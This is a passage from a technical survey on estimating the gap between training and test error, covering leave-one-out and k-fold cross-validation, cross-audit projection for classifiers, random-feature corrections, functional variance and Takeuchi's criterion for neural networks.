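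They also proved that true leave-one-out error, computed by running descent on the other $n-1$ observations, is uniformly consistent for the test error along the whole path. Choosing the stopping time with the lowest leave-one-out error therefore gives nearly the lowest test error on the path. The true function can be nonlinear, and the inputs and noise need only satisfy a tail condition that normal variables meet. Running descent $n$ times takes a lot of computation, so they derived a different shortcut that reproduces the leave-one-out errors exactly with less.

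### Dependent and heavy-tailed observations

Leave-one-out cross-validation works because the model has not seen the observation left out. Suppose a clerk enters each of five measurements twice, giving ten numbers with noise variance 1. If we fit their mean, each number has leverage 0.1, and the expected training error is 0.8. Leave-one-out error and GCV both average $0.8/0.9^2=0.99$, which is below the noise variance, while the test error is 1.2. They are too low because when we remove a number, its copy remains in the training data. If we know about the copies, we can use the leverage for five measurements, 0.2, and get $0.8/0.8^2=1.25$, the test error of a mean of four measurements.

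Measurements taken close together in time partly duplicate one another. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that when normally distributed inputs are correlated across observations, GCV fails to estimate the test error of ridge regression on a new, independent observation. The paper's corrected version, CorrGCV, multiplies the training error by a different factor that accounts for the correlations. It is asymptotically exact when the noise has the same correlations across observations as the inputs.

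The condition on the noise is needed because a single multiplier must correct two parts of the training error, one from missed signal and one from noise. With independent observations, each part is $(1-\bar h)^2$ times its counterpart in the test error, so dividing by $(1-\bar h)^2$ corrects both. When inputs and noise share the same correlations, the two parts still have a common factor, but it is no longer $(1-\bar h)^2$. When their correlations differ, the parts need different factors, so no single multiplier works for every mixture of signal and noise.

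In simulations, Atanasov and colleagues let the correlation between observations decay exponentially with the time between them. With a decay time of 0.01 steps, all versions of GCV agreed. With a decay time of 100 steps, versions based on earlier proposals overestimated or underestimated the test error, while CorrGCV matched it. An extension handles test points correlated with the training data, as in forecasting. Testing a forecast soon after the training period makes its long-term accuracy look better than it is, and the theory gives the size of this effect if we know the correlations.

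Luo, Li and Sur (2024), in *ROTI-GCV*, take another approach, which also covers some heavy-tailed inputs. They assume that rotating the input axes does not change the distribution of the input matrix. For each ridge penalty, the training error then approaches a weighted sum of the signal strength and the noise variance, and we can compute the weights from the singular values of $X$. They fit ridge regression at many penalties, use least squares to estimate the signal strength and noise variance from the resulting equations, and put these estimates into a formula for the test error.

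This method is uniformly consistent for positive penalties bounded away from zero. It assumes that the true coefficients have no special relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Luo and colleagues note that real signals often align with those directions, and give a modified version for that case. They describe leave-one-out error as inconsistent for heavy-tailed inputs too. But if the observations are independent, its expected value is the test error of a model fitted to $n-1$ of them, so any inconsistency must come from its variability.

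### What splitting into folds changes

A common alternative to leaving out one observation at a time is $k$-fold cross-validation. We split the data into $k$ equal parts, predict each part with a model fitted to the others, and average the losses. This requires only $k$ fits, usually five or ten. On average, the result equals the test error of a model fitted to $n(1-1/k)$ observations, which can differ greatly from the test error at $n$ near the interpolation threshold.

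The table gives exact expected values for least squares, or minimum-norm least squares past the threshold, with 100 independent observations of standard normal inputs, $\sigma^2=1$ and $b^2=0.25$.

| $p$ | Test error | Leave-one-out | Ten-fold | Five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.28 | 2.72 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 12.25 | infinite | 9.92 |
| 110 | 12.13 | 10.93 | 5.78 | 3.83 |
| 300 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.55 |

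Below the threshold, a smaller sample usually makes predictions worse, so the estimates are too high. In the last two rows the estimates are too low, because removing observations moves the model further from the threshold. The peak in the estimated error also moves, to around $p=90$ with ten-fold splitting, which fits each model to 90 observations, and to around $p=80$ with five-fold splitting.

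More data does not remove this bias if $p/n$ stays the same, because each fit still leaves out the same fraction of the data. At $p=n/2$, the five-fold estimate tends to $2.67\sigma^2$ and the test error to $2\sigma^2$. Leave-one-out cross-validation omits only a fraction $1/n$ of the sample from each fit, so its bias vanishes as $n$ grows if $p/n$ tends to a constant other than 1. However, $k$-fold splitting needs only a few fits and no hat matrix, so we can use it when the leave-one-out shortcut is invalid and $n$ refits would take too much computation.

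## Second-order bias in the error rate of classifiers

In regression, $K$-fold cross-validation is biased mainly because each fit uses only part of the data. For classifiers, it can fail in another way. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, found that for linear classifiers that minimise the number of training mistakes, ten-fold cross-validation can estimate the error rate within one class less accurately than the training error does. The explanation for this also gives a second-order term for the optimism, of size $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/n$.

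### Counting mistakes

The loss is now 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so the training error is the share of training observations that the classifier gets wrong. As we move the boundary between the two predicted classes, this share stays the same until the boundary crosses an observation, and then it jumps. Akaike's and Takeuchi's derivations expand the training loss around its minimum, which we cannot do with a step function. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (2020) notes that, because of these jumps, people mostly train classifiers on a smooth substitute for this loss.

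Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, give a short argument for the rate at which the fitted boundary approaches the best one. Let $d$ be the distance between them. The test error averages over all inputs, so it is smooth, and it exceeds its minimum by about $d^2$. The training error adds chance variation. Only the observations between the two boundaries affect the difference in mistakes, and there are about $nd$ of them, so the chance part of the difference is about $\sqrt{nd}/n=\sqrt{d/n}$. The fitted boundary can stray only as far as chance can make up for the higher test error:

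$$d^2\approx\sqrt{d/n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\approx n^{-1/3}.$$

The excess test error and the optimism are then both of order $n^{-2/3}$. With a smooth loss, the chance part would be about $d/\sqrt n$, which gives $d\approx n^{-1/2}$ and the usual optimism of order $1/n$. *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) proves a general limit theorem for estimators that converge at the slower rate $n^{-1/3}$.

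### Huang's theorem

Suppose we have $n_0$ observations from class 0 and $n_1$ from class 1, with $n=n_0+n_1$ and a fixed number of features $p$. A linear classifier $\theta$ predicts class 1 when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be its training error within each class, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the test errors. The overall errors are

$$T=\omega T_0+(1-\omega)T_1,\qquad R=\omega R_0+(1-\omega)R_1,$$

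where the user chooses the weight $\omega$. The fitted classifier $\hat\theta$ minimises $T$, and $\theta^*$ minimises $R$. If $\theta^*$ is unique, the features have smooth distributions and $R$ curves upwards at $\theta^*$, Huang's theorem gives

$$T(\hat\theta)-R(\hat\theta)=\big[T(\theta^*)-R(\theta^*)\big]+n^{-2/3}\,W(U)+\cdots$$

The bracketed term is the sampling error of a classifier chosen before seeing the data. It has mean zero and is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the training error is unbiased to first order in the expansion. The optimism comes from the second-order term, whose limit $W(U)$ is always negative.

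With one feature, the boundary is just a threshold. Measure its distance $s$ from the best threshold in units of $n^{-1/3}$. As the threshold moves away, it passes observations one at a time, and each changes the number of mistakes by one. The difference between the actual and the expected change behaves like a random walk, which becomes Brownian motion $W(s)$ in the limit, with $W(0)=0$. The expected change is a parabola, $\frac12s^THs$, where $H$ is the curvature of the test error. The fitted threshold $U$ is the lowest point of the sum

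$$Z(s)=W(s)+\tfrac12s^THs.$$

Since $Z(0)=0$, the minimum of $Z$ cannot be positive, so $W(U)\le-\frac12U^THU<0$. The fit has moved to a point where chance produced unusually few mistakes. With more features, $W$ is a random surface whose variance still grows in proportion to distance.

In least squares with few parameters, the training error is as far below the best predictor's error as the test error is above it. Here the training error is three times as far below. To see why, multiply the parabola by a number $a$. Huang's proof uses the fact that $W(cs)$ has the same distribution as $\sqrt c\,W(s)$, and rescaling $s$ accordingly shows that the expected minimum of $Z$ is proportional to $a^{-1/3}$. Its derivative at $a=1$ is the expected height of the parabola at $U$, so

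$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12U^THU\big]=-\tfrac13\,\mathbb{E}[Z(U)].$$

The left side is the excess test error, and $-\mathbb{E}[Z(U)]$ is the amount by which fitting lowers the training error, both in units of $n^{-2/3}$. The excess test error is therefore a quarter of the optimism.

Huang's first example uses 100 observations per class and $\omega=0.25$. The single feature is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1. The best threshold is −0.60, where the error is 0.725 in class 0, 0.055 in class 1 and 0.223 overall. For these distributions, the limit gives an expected training error of about 0.202 and an expected test error of about 0.229.

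The general proof that training error is optimistic applies to the overall error but not to each class separately, because the classifier minimises only the weighted sum. Huang showed that both classes' training errors are still too low on average. Let $U_0$ minimise the parabola plus class 0's part of the noise. Because this ignores class 1's noise, that noise averages zero at $U_0$. The actual fit $U$ has a lower total than $U_0$, but it can't be lower on the part that $U_0$ minimises. Class 1's noise must therefore be lower at $U$ than at $U_0$, which makes it negative on average at $U$. Exchanging the classes proves the same for class 0.

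### Cross-validation within one class

At the best boundary, a small shift in the threshold changes the error within each class but barely changes the overall test error. In Huang's example, moving the threshold by 0.1 changes the class 0 error by about 0.033 and the class 1 error by about 0.011 in the opposite direction. The overall test error, which is their weighted sum, changes by only 0.0004.

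The $K$ models in cross-validation have boundaries and within-class errors that differ from those of the full fit by an amount of order $n^{-1/3}$. The training error is computed on the full fit itself, so its only inaccuracies are sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the smaller optimism. For large samples and a fixed $K$, cross-validation is therefore less accurate than the training error within each class, even though it has less bias.

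Differences between boundaries affect the overall error only through the parabola. Cross-validation is then as accurate as the training error to first order in negative powers of $n$, and its second-order bias is positive. Huang's formula for this bias is the excess test error times $\left[(K/(K-1))^{2/3}-1\right]$, where $K$ is the number of folds. Since the excess test error is a quarter of the optimism, the bias is about 15% of the optimism for two folds and 2% for ten.

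Michael Kearns and Dana Ron showed in 1997 that leave-one-out error is essentially no worse than training error for a class of stable classifiers, as Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) recount in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*. That result concerns the overall error, so it doesn't conflict with Huang's finding.

Nachum and colleagues also show that the overall estimate can be poor when two classifiers are equally good. In their example, the classifier ignores the features and predicts whichever label is more common in the training data. Suppose 100 coin-flip labels split evenly, which happens in about 8% of samples. Leaving out any observation puts the opposite label in the majority, so all 100 left-out predictions are wrong. The leave-one-out error is then 100%, while the training and test errors are both 50%. For $k$ folds, they prove that the mean squared error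 of cross-validation in this example is of order $\sqrt k/n$, compared with $1/n$ for $n$ independent test observations. Huang's theorem excludes such ties by assuming a unique best classifier.

### Cross-audit projection

Huang's remedy keeps the training error of the full fit and uses the folds only to estimate its optimism. The procedure, called cross-audit projection (CAP), has these steps:

1. Split each class at random into $K$ equal folds.
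2. For each fold, fit the classifier to the other folds. Record its error on the data used to fit it and its error on the fold left out.
3. Average both errors over the $K$ fits. The second average minus the first estimates the optimism of a classifier fitted to $n(K-1)/K$ observations.
4. Multiply this difference by $((K-1)/K)^{2/3}$, because the optimism shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$, and add the result to the training error of the full fit.

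Huang does this for each class and then takes the weighted sum. In the simulations and the application, Huang first converts the error rates with the inverse normal distribution function, so that the corrected rates stay between 0 and 1.

In the example with one feature, using two folds leaves 50 observations per class for each fit. The limit then gives expected training and test errors of 0.190 and 0.233, a gap of 0.043. Multiplying by $(1/2)^{2/3}=0.63$ reduces the gap to 0.027, and adding this to the full fit's training error of 0.202 gives 0.229, the expected test error. Ordinary two-fold cross-validation would report 0.233.

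CAP avoids the slow rate within a class because step 3 compares two errors of the same model. When a partial fit has an unusual boundary, both errors shift together and the shift cancels. Huang proved that the remaining error has no bias of order $n^{-2/3}$, either overall or within a class.

The exponent in step 4 depends on the data. For one feature, Mohammadi and van de Geer showed that the excess error is of order $1/n$ if the probability of class 1 jumps across one half at the boundary, and approaches $n^{-1/2}$ if the probability is very flat there. The correct multiplier therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.71 for two folds, but between 0.90 and 0.95 for ten. Huang suggests an exponent of 1/2 when the true one is unknown. With ten folds, this leaves a bias of at most about 5% of the optimism, provided the optimism shrinks no faster than $1/n$.

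### Simulations and breast cancer data

Huang simulated four types of data with three or six features and 100 to 500 observations per class, using 1,000 datasets for each setting and $\omega=0.25$. The table shows one type with three features, for which the best linear classifier has an error of 0.54 in class 0 and 0.052 in class 1. CAP used two folds and 16 random splits. The bootstrap method estimates the optimism by refitting the classifier to 100 resamples drawn with replacement. The last three columns give the average absolute difference between each estimate and the fitted classifier's true error.

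| Per class | Estimate | Overall bias | Overall | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Training error | −0.036 | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| 100 | Bootstrap | −0.013 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| 100 | Ten-fold | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| 100 | CAP | −0.002 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| 500 | Training error | −0.014 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 500 | Bootstrap | −0.004 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
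| 500 | Ten-fold | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 500 | CAP | −0.001 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The optimism fell from 0.036 with 100 observations per class to 0.014 with 500. At a rate of $n^{-2/3}$ it would have fallen to 0.012, and at $1/n$ to 0.007. Two-fold cross-validation, repeated 16 times, had a bias of 0.010 at the smaller sample size and 0.002 at the larger. In the limit, this bias should be 15% of the optimism, or 0.005 and 0.002, so the limit describes the larger sample better.

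Ten-fold cross-validation is less accurate than the training error in class 0 but not in class 1, partly because of the choice of $\omega$. For the weighted sum to be flat at the best boundary, the class 0 error must change three times as fast as the class 1 error, so the same difference between boundaries changes the class 0 error three times as much. Repeating the ten-fold split 16 times lowered the average difference in class 0 only from 0.025 to 0.024 at the larger sample size.

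The bootstrap does nearly as well as CAP in this table, apart from its remaining bias. However, a theoretical reason for caution is that the ordinary bootstrap does not reproduce the limiting distribution of estimators that converge at the rate $n^{-1/3}$, as *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) notes.

Huang also applied the methods to data from 64 women with breast cancer and 52 healthy volunteers, using glucose, resistin, age and body mass index. One classifier chose all its coefficients to minimise training mistakes. The other took its coefficients from logistic regression and chose only the threshold to minimise mistakes. Healthy volunteers were class 0, again with weight 0.25.

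| Estimate | Mistakes: overall | Healthy | Cancer | Logistic: overall | Healthy | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.148 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.173 | 0.365 | 0.109 |
| Bootstrap | 0.192 | 0.580 | 0.063 | 0.203 | 0.418 | 0.131 |
| Ten-fold | 0.233 | 0.558 | 0.125 | 0.214 | 0.481 | 0.125 |
| CAP | 0.217 | 0.612 | 0.085 | 0.223 | 0.429 | 0.154 |

The first classifier missed 2 of the 64 cancers in the training data, and CAP estimates that it would miss 8.5% of new ones. Huang interprets the CAP estimates as favouring this classifier, while ten-fold cross-validation favours the logistic one. The difference of 0.006 between the two overall CAP estimates is weak evidence, since the sampling error of each is about 0.03. Predicting cancer for everyone would have an overall error of 0.25, not much worse than either classifier. There was no separate test set, so we cannot tell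 from these data which estimate is closest to the truth.

### If the number of features grew with the sample

Huang's theorem assumes that the number of features stays fixed as $n$ grows, so it does not cover interpolating classifiers. A linear classifier can reach zero training error with $p$ well below $n$. If the features are normal, the labels are coin flips and the boundary passes through the origin, a perfect fit exists with probability 1/2 at $p=n/2$. For a wide range of two-class models, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) establishes a threshold on $p/n$ above which the data are separable and ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows that a strong signal makes separation likely at a smaller $p/n$.

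The proof would first need a new rate for the boundary. Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019), in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions*, proved that the boundary's distance from the best one is at most of order $(p\log(n/p)/n)^{1/3}$ when $p/n$ tends to zero. No method can improve on $(p/n)^{1/3}$ in the worst case without further assumptions. Ignoring the logarithm, this suggests that the optimism is of order $(p/n)^{2/3}$, so doubling $p$ would multiply it by 1.59. In Huang's simulations with 100 observations per class, adding three uninformative features to the data in the first table raised the optimism from 0.036 to 0.057, a factor of 1.58.

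If this rate is right, the optimism is larger than the sampling error, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$, once $p$ exceeds about $n^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is only 10 features for 10,000 observations. The optimism would then no longer be a second-order term. The multiplier in CAP might still work, because $p$ is the same in the full fit and the partial fits, but the proof would need a limit for random surfaces of growing dimension.

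When $p/n$ stays constant, the fitted boundary generally does not approach the best one, and we can no longer approximate the test error by a quadratic around the best boundary. The training error may also have many near-minima that are far apart. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Montanari and Zhou, 2026) studies this situation for normal features. It calculates the training error that a particular efficient algorithm reaches and the corresponding test error, rather than analysing a single minimiser. Its theorems require a continuous loss, so they cover smoothed versions of the mistake count but not the count itself.

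When classifiers can fit the training data exactly, we again need another rule to choose one, such as taking the boundary farthest from the nearest observations. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (2020) bounds the test error of that rule but does not estimate the gap between training and test error for a given dataset. CAP does not estimate it either. A classifier that fits the full dataset perfectly also fits every subset, so all the training errors in the procedure are zero. Without the normal conversion, CAP returns the K-fold cross-validation error times $((K-1)/K)^{2/3}$. For coin-flip labels, whose true error is 50%, this averages 31% with two folds and 47% with ten. With the conversion, the estimate is undefined because an error rate of zero is converted to minus infinity.

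## The gap in random-feature models and neural networks

Interest in exact fits comes mainly from neural networks, but the hat matrix is defined for linear methods. Random-feature models lie between linear regression and neural networks, because they are networks in which only the last layer is trained. The earlier layers keep their random starting weights and turn each input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $M$ features, where $M$ is the width. The last layer is a ridge regression on these features.

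For a fixed draw of the random weights, fitting a random-feature model is linear regression with $p=M$, so the leave-one-out shortcut and GCV apply unchanged. But the training and test errors now also depend on the draw.

### A series in one over the width

Let the rows of $\Phi$ be the feature vectors of the $n$ training inputs, and let $K=\Phi\Phi^T/M$. Each entry of $K$ is the average product of two inputs' features. If $\gamma$ is the ridge penalty on this scale, our earlier formula for ridge residuals gives a training error of

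$$\frac{\gamma^2}{n}\,\big\|(K+\gamma I)^{-1}y\big\|^2.$$

As the width grows, $K$ approaches a fixed matrix and the model approaches kernel regression. At finite width, $K$ fluctuates around its mean $G$, and the variance of its entries is of order $1/M$. In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, Kim (2026) calculated how these fluctuations change the training and test errors, averaged over draws of the features with the training data held fixed.

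One training observation is enough to see the effect on the training error. $K$ is then a single number, and the training error is proportional to $1/(K+\gamma)^2$. This function is convex, so fluctuations raise its average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1{(K+\gamma)^2}\Big]\approx\frac1{(G+\gamma)^2}+\frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(K)}{(G+\gamma)^4}.$$

With 100 independent standard normal features, $G=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(K)=0.02$. If $\gamma=0.1$, the correction raises the training error by about 5%. Kim's correction for $n$ observations has the same form, with matrices in place of numbers. It requires only the responses, the penalty, $G$ and the covariances between the entries of $K$.

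The test error requires more. With one training observation, the prediction at a new input is $ky/(K+\gamma)$, where $k$ is the average product of the new input's features and the training input's. Since $k$ and $K$ come from the same random weights, they fluctuate together. Writing $g$ for the mean of $k$, we find that fluctuations change the average of $k/(K+\gamma)$ by about

$$\frac{g\,\mathrm{Var}(K)}{(G+\gamma)^3}-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,K)}{(G+\gamma)^2}.$$

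Suppose the new input has the same features as the training input, so that $k=K$. In the example with 100 features, the correction is $0.0150 - 0.0165 = -0.0015$. Without the covariance between $k$ and $K$, it would be $+0.0150$, which has the wrong sign and is ten times too large.

Kim proved that no formula can give the test correction from the training inputs alone. Two models can have the same features as each other at every training input but differ at a new input, where one has features that are all zero and the other has the features of the first training input. They have the same $K$ and the same training error for every draw, but they make different predictions at the new input.

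In the simulations, Kim used 32 training inputs, networks with up to five layers of random features, and widths from 256 to 2048, so every model was overparameterised. The targets were a sine, a cubic and an absolute value, without noise. Kim averaged the errors over 6,000 draws and compared them with the values computed from the mean kernel, with and without the correction. In all 126 comparisons at $\gamma=0.1$, which covered the training error, the test error and their gap, the correction reduced the discrepancy by a factor of at least 10.7, with a median of 72. These factors are conservative because they compare the ends of confidence intervals. In another experiment, Kim left the covariances between training and new inputs out of the correction, which made the discrepancy in the test error 2.6 to 4.1 times as large as with no correction.

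The expansion is in $1/M$ with $n$ fixed, so doubling the width halves the correction, but adding data does not always reduce it. As the sample grew, the correction to the training error fell at $\gamma=0.01$ and rose at $\gamma=0.2$. Kim also expands around the mean kernel at the actual width. With one random layer, this is the infinite-width kernel. With more layers, the mean kernel changes with the width, and the correction does not include that change.

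The expansion is accurate only if the fluctuations remain small after multiplication by $(G+\gamma I)^{-1}$, which is large when the penalty is small, so width alone is not enough. The corrected test error was typically off by 8% in a difficult case with weak regularisation ($\gamma=0.005$), and by 0.004% at $\gamma=0.5$. Kim's error bounds become infinite as $\gamma$ goes to zero, so they do not cover exact fits. The test correction helps explain the gap, but we cannot compute it from a training set because it also depends on the true function and the distribution of new inputs.

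### Functional variance

Functional variance estimates the gap from the training data. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where fitting a model produces a posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data. For each observation, we calculate the variance of its log-likelihood across parameters drawn from the posterior, then add up these variances to get the functional variance. Sumio Watanabe showed in 2010 that it estimates the gap for Bayesian models with a fixed number of parameters when the sample is large.

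Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, extended this result to linear regression with $p\ge n$. They assume normal noise with known variance $\sigma^2$ in the fitted model, and a normal prior centred on zero. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the ridge estimate. Under it, the prediction at $x_i$ has mean $\hat y_i$ and variance $\sigma^2h_i$, where $h_i$ is the leverage. Calculating the variance of the log-likelihood gives

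$$\text{functional variance}=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{h_ir_i^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{h_i^2}2\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of the ridge fit.

Okuno and Yano define the gap for a model drawn at random from the posterior. They measure it at the training inputs, summing squared errors over observations and dividing by $2\sigma^2$. The random draw adds the same amount to the training and test errors, so the gap equals $\sum_ih_i$, the classical degrees of freedom. Functional variance therefore estimates fixed-X optimism and does not include the excess variance or excess bias at new inputs.

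Functional variance does not vanish at an exact fit because only the first term of the formula, a Takeuchi-type correction, is zero there. The second term comes from the spread of the posterior around the ridge fit, and it tends to $n/2$ as the penalty goes to zero and every leverage approaches 1. The true gap tends to $n$, so functional variance recovers half of it. In the limit Sakata studied, the posterior shrinks to a single point, so the second term disappears and functional variance reduces to Takeuchi's criterion.

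For least squares with a correct model, $r_i^2$ has mean $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$, so each observation contributes $h_i-h_i^2/2$ on average, compared with a true contribution of $h_i$. Functional variance is correct to first order in the leverage but misses a second-order term. Okuno and Yano's theorem holds because its assumptions make the leverages small. They keep the penalty per observation fixed and the total variance of the inputs bounded however many inputs there are, so the degrees of freedom stay bounded as $n$ grows and the average leverage falls like $1/n$. Although the model has more parameters than observations, it is far from fitting the observations exactly.

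In linear simulations with $p=1.5n$, the functional variance was close to the true gap when there were few degrees of freedom. With 800 observations and input variances that fell off as $1/i^2$, the true gap was 4.46 and the functional variance averaged 4.37. With variances proportional to $1/i$, which violates the theorem's conditions, the values were 43.5 and 40.3. With 200 observations, the average leverage was higher, and the functional variance was 24.7 while the true gap was 30.0.

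### The Langevin estimate on small networks

We can't usually write down the posterior of a neural network. Okuno and Yano sample from it approximately with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added to every step. They start at the fitted parameters, record each observation's log-likelihood as the parameters change, and add up the variances of these log-likelihoods across observations. The method needs only first derivatives and one trained model. In a linear example with 100 observations and 2,000 parameters, it took 5 seconds, compared with 19 for sampling from the exact posterior.

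Their simulated networks had 5 to 15 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 to 150 tanh units. The table gives the gap for the smallest and largest networks, in the same units as before.

| Observations | Parameters | Measured gap | Langevin estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 5.78 | 2.90 |
| 50 | 2550 | 15.94 | 7.28 |
| 500 | 350 | 8.85 | 7.72 |
| 500 | 2550 | 31.24 | 26.32 |
| 1000 | 350 | 9.13 | 8.86 |
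| 1000 | 2550 | 31.87 | 32.81 |

The largest network had 2,550 parameters and a gap of about 32, the same as a linear regression with 32 parameters. None of these networks fitted its data exactly, since an exact fit would have a gap equal to the number of observations, $n$. Training ran for only $0.3n$ steps, or 15 steps when $n = 50$.

With 50 observations, the estimate was about half the gap. For the smaller network, the gap corresponds to an average leverage of about 0.12, and at that leverage omitting the second-order term would lower the estimate by only about 6%. A more likely cause is that the simulation was too short. The added noise spreads the parameters slowly along directions where the total loss is nearly flat, and the total loss is flatter with fewer observations.

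Okuno and Yano also tested seven real datasets with 208 to 949 observations, using networks with 700 to 1,800 parameters. They compared the training loss plus the Langevin estimate with the ten-fold cross-validation error. The two differed by 0.14 or less, on values between 0.42 and 0.67. Their rank correlation across datasets was 0.75, compared with −0.75 for the training loss alone. However, each cross-validation run started from a network already trained on the full dataset, including the held-out fold. Any information retained from that fold would make the cross-validation error too low, and it was below the corrected training loss in six of the seven datasets.

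### Takeuchi's criterion on trained networks

Takeuchi's correction multiplies the gradient variance by the inverse of the curvature. In a trained network, the loss hardly changes along most directions in parameter space, so the curvature matrix has many eigenvalues near zero and its inverse is useless. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, dropped every eigenvalue below a fixed fraction of the largest and inverted the rest. They argue that curvature alone, often called the flatness of a minimum, cannot determine the gap because it doesn't measure how much the training sample differs from the population.

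Both matrices are defined on the true data distribution, not on the training sample. The correction therefore does not vanish at an exact fit, because new observations still have nonzero gradients. But if there are enough new observations to estimate these matrices, the same observations could be used to measure the test error directly.

Removing directions with little curvature can also leave far too many directions. In Okuno and Yano's linear simulation, the gap was 4.46, but Takeuchi's criterion estimated it as 788 when they removed only directions with zero curvature, and as 278 with a higher cut-off. The estimate was in effect a count of the remaining directions. The residuals came from a ridge fit, which barely uses most directions, but the inverted curvature left out the ridge penalty and so gave each direction full weight.

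Thomas and colleagues found that the criterion correlated with the gap in small networks. They also proposed a version that is faster to compute, which divides the trace of the gradient variance by the trace of the curvature. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) gives a less favourable explanation of their results. The experiments had few classes, so the traces consisted mostly of the many small eigenvalues and contained little information about the distance between classes. In multinomial logistic regression, these small eigenvalues grow with the share of wrong answers, so the ratio may follow the error rate without measuring what causes the gap.

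Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained more than 5,000 networks on four datasets, using 12 architectures and up to about 134 million parameters. Even for a small image classifier, computing the exact criterion would take nearly 200 terabytes of memory, so they used approximations, such as keeping only the diagonals of the two matrices.

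The approximate criterion correlated well with the gap only near the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training. Its output is then almost linear in the weight changes, and training amounts to kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The correlation disappeared outside this regime, where most practical networks operate because their features change as they learn.

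The theory behind the criterion is weaker than these experiments suggest. Naganuma and colleagues prove that it equals the gap if the loss has a unique minimiser and the fitted parameters are approximately normal around the best ones. These are classical conditions, suited to a large sample and few parameters, but the paper uses a high ratio of parameters to observations as a sign that a network is near the kernel regime. In linear regression, the estimated correction at such a ratio is zero once the fit is exact. A good correlation means that the criterion ranks networks by their gap, which is enough to discard unpromising training runs early, as Naganuma and colleagues did. Estimating test error by adding the criterion to the training error also requires the criterion to be the right size.

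### How far a network's gap is from that of its kernel

Luo and Zhu measured optimism directly by simulating many training and test sets. They compared a ReLU network with 50 units in one hidden layer, kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, ridge regression, and two simple models, a straight line and a line with a bend at zero. They varied the true function in steps from a bent line, through a flat one, to a straight one. Each training set had 1,000 observations of a single input.

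The network's optimism was close to that of whichever simple model was correct. Kernel regression had lower optimism than the simple models when they were wrong, but higher optimism than the network for every true function except the flat one. The neural tangent kernel therefore did not reproduce the network's gap, even in a problem with one input. The network's optimism rose above its usual low level when the noise was stronger, even after Luo and Zhu divided it by the noise variance. This network was not overparameterised with 1,000 observations, so the experiment does not show how the comparison would turn out at an exact fit.

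### Following the gap through training

Takeuchi's correction uses only the final model, where the gradients may have vanished. Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead add up the gap as it develops. They train one model on all the data and another without observation $i$, from the same starting weights, and compare the two models' losses on that observation. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the average difference over all observations after training for time $t$. This is the leave-one-out error minus the training error, and it satisfies

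$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-c(t)\,\Delta+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma(t)}{n-1},\qquad\Delta(0)=0,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients across training observations.

The last term increases the difference between the two models. If $g_i$ is the gradient for observation $i$ and $\bar g$ is the average gradient, leaving out the observation changes the average by $(g_i-\bar g)/(n-1)$, up to sign. Multiplying this by $g_i$ and averaging over observations gives the trace. The factor $c(t)$ describes how strongly the models' shared data reduce the difference between their losses.

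If the loss in the ten-measurement example is half the squared error, the last term averages 0.1 throughout training. The factor $c$ settles at 0.95, so $\Delta$ levels off at $0.1/0.95$, or about 0.106. This is half the difference between the leave-one-out error of 1.11 and the training error of 0.9.

As a network approaches an exact fit, its gradients and the last term go to zero, but the gap already accumulated remains. Yang and Chaudhari proved that in linear regression past the interpolation threshold, both $c$ and the last term decay exponentially. The limiting gap they found agrees with the known one below, at and above the threshold.

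The estimate was tested on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR). $\Delta$ was computed from 100 reduced datasets, each leaving out a small group of observations, for instance 100 of 50,000. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

| Network | Data | Observations | Estimated test loss | Measured test loss |
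|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, 2 classes | 50,000 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Fully connected | MNIST, 10 classes | 1,100 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST, 10 classes | 1,100 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Fully connected | CIFAR, 2 classes | 2,000 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR, 2 classes | 2,000 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
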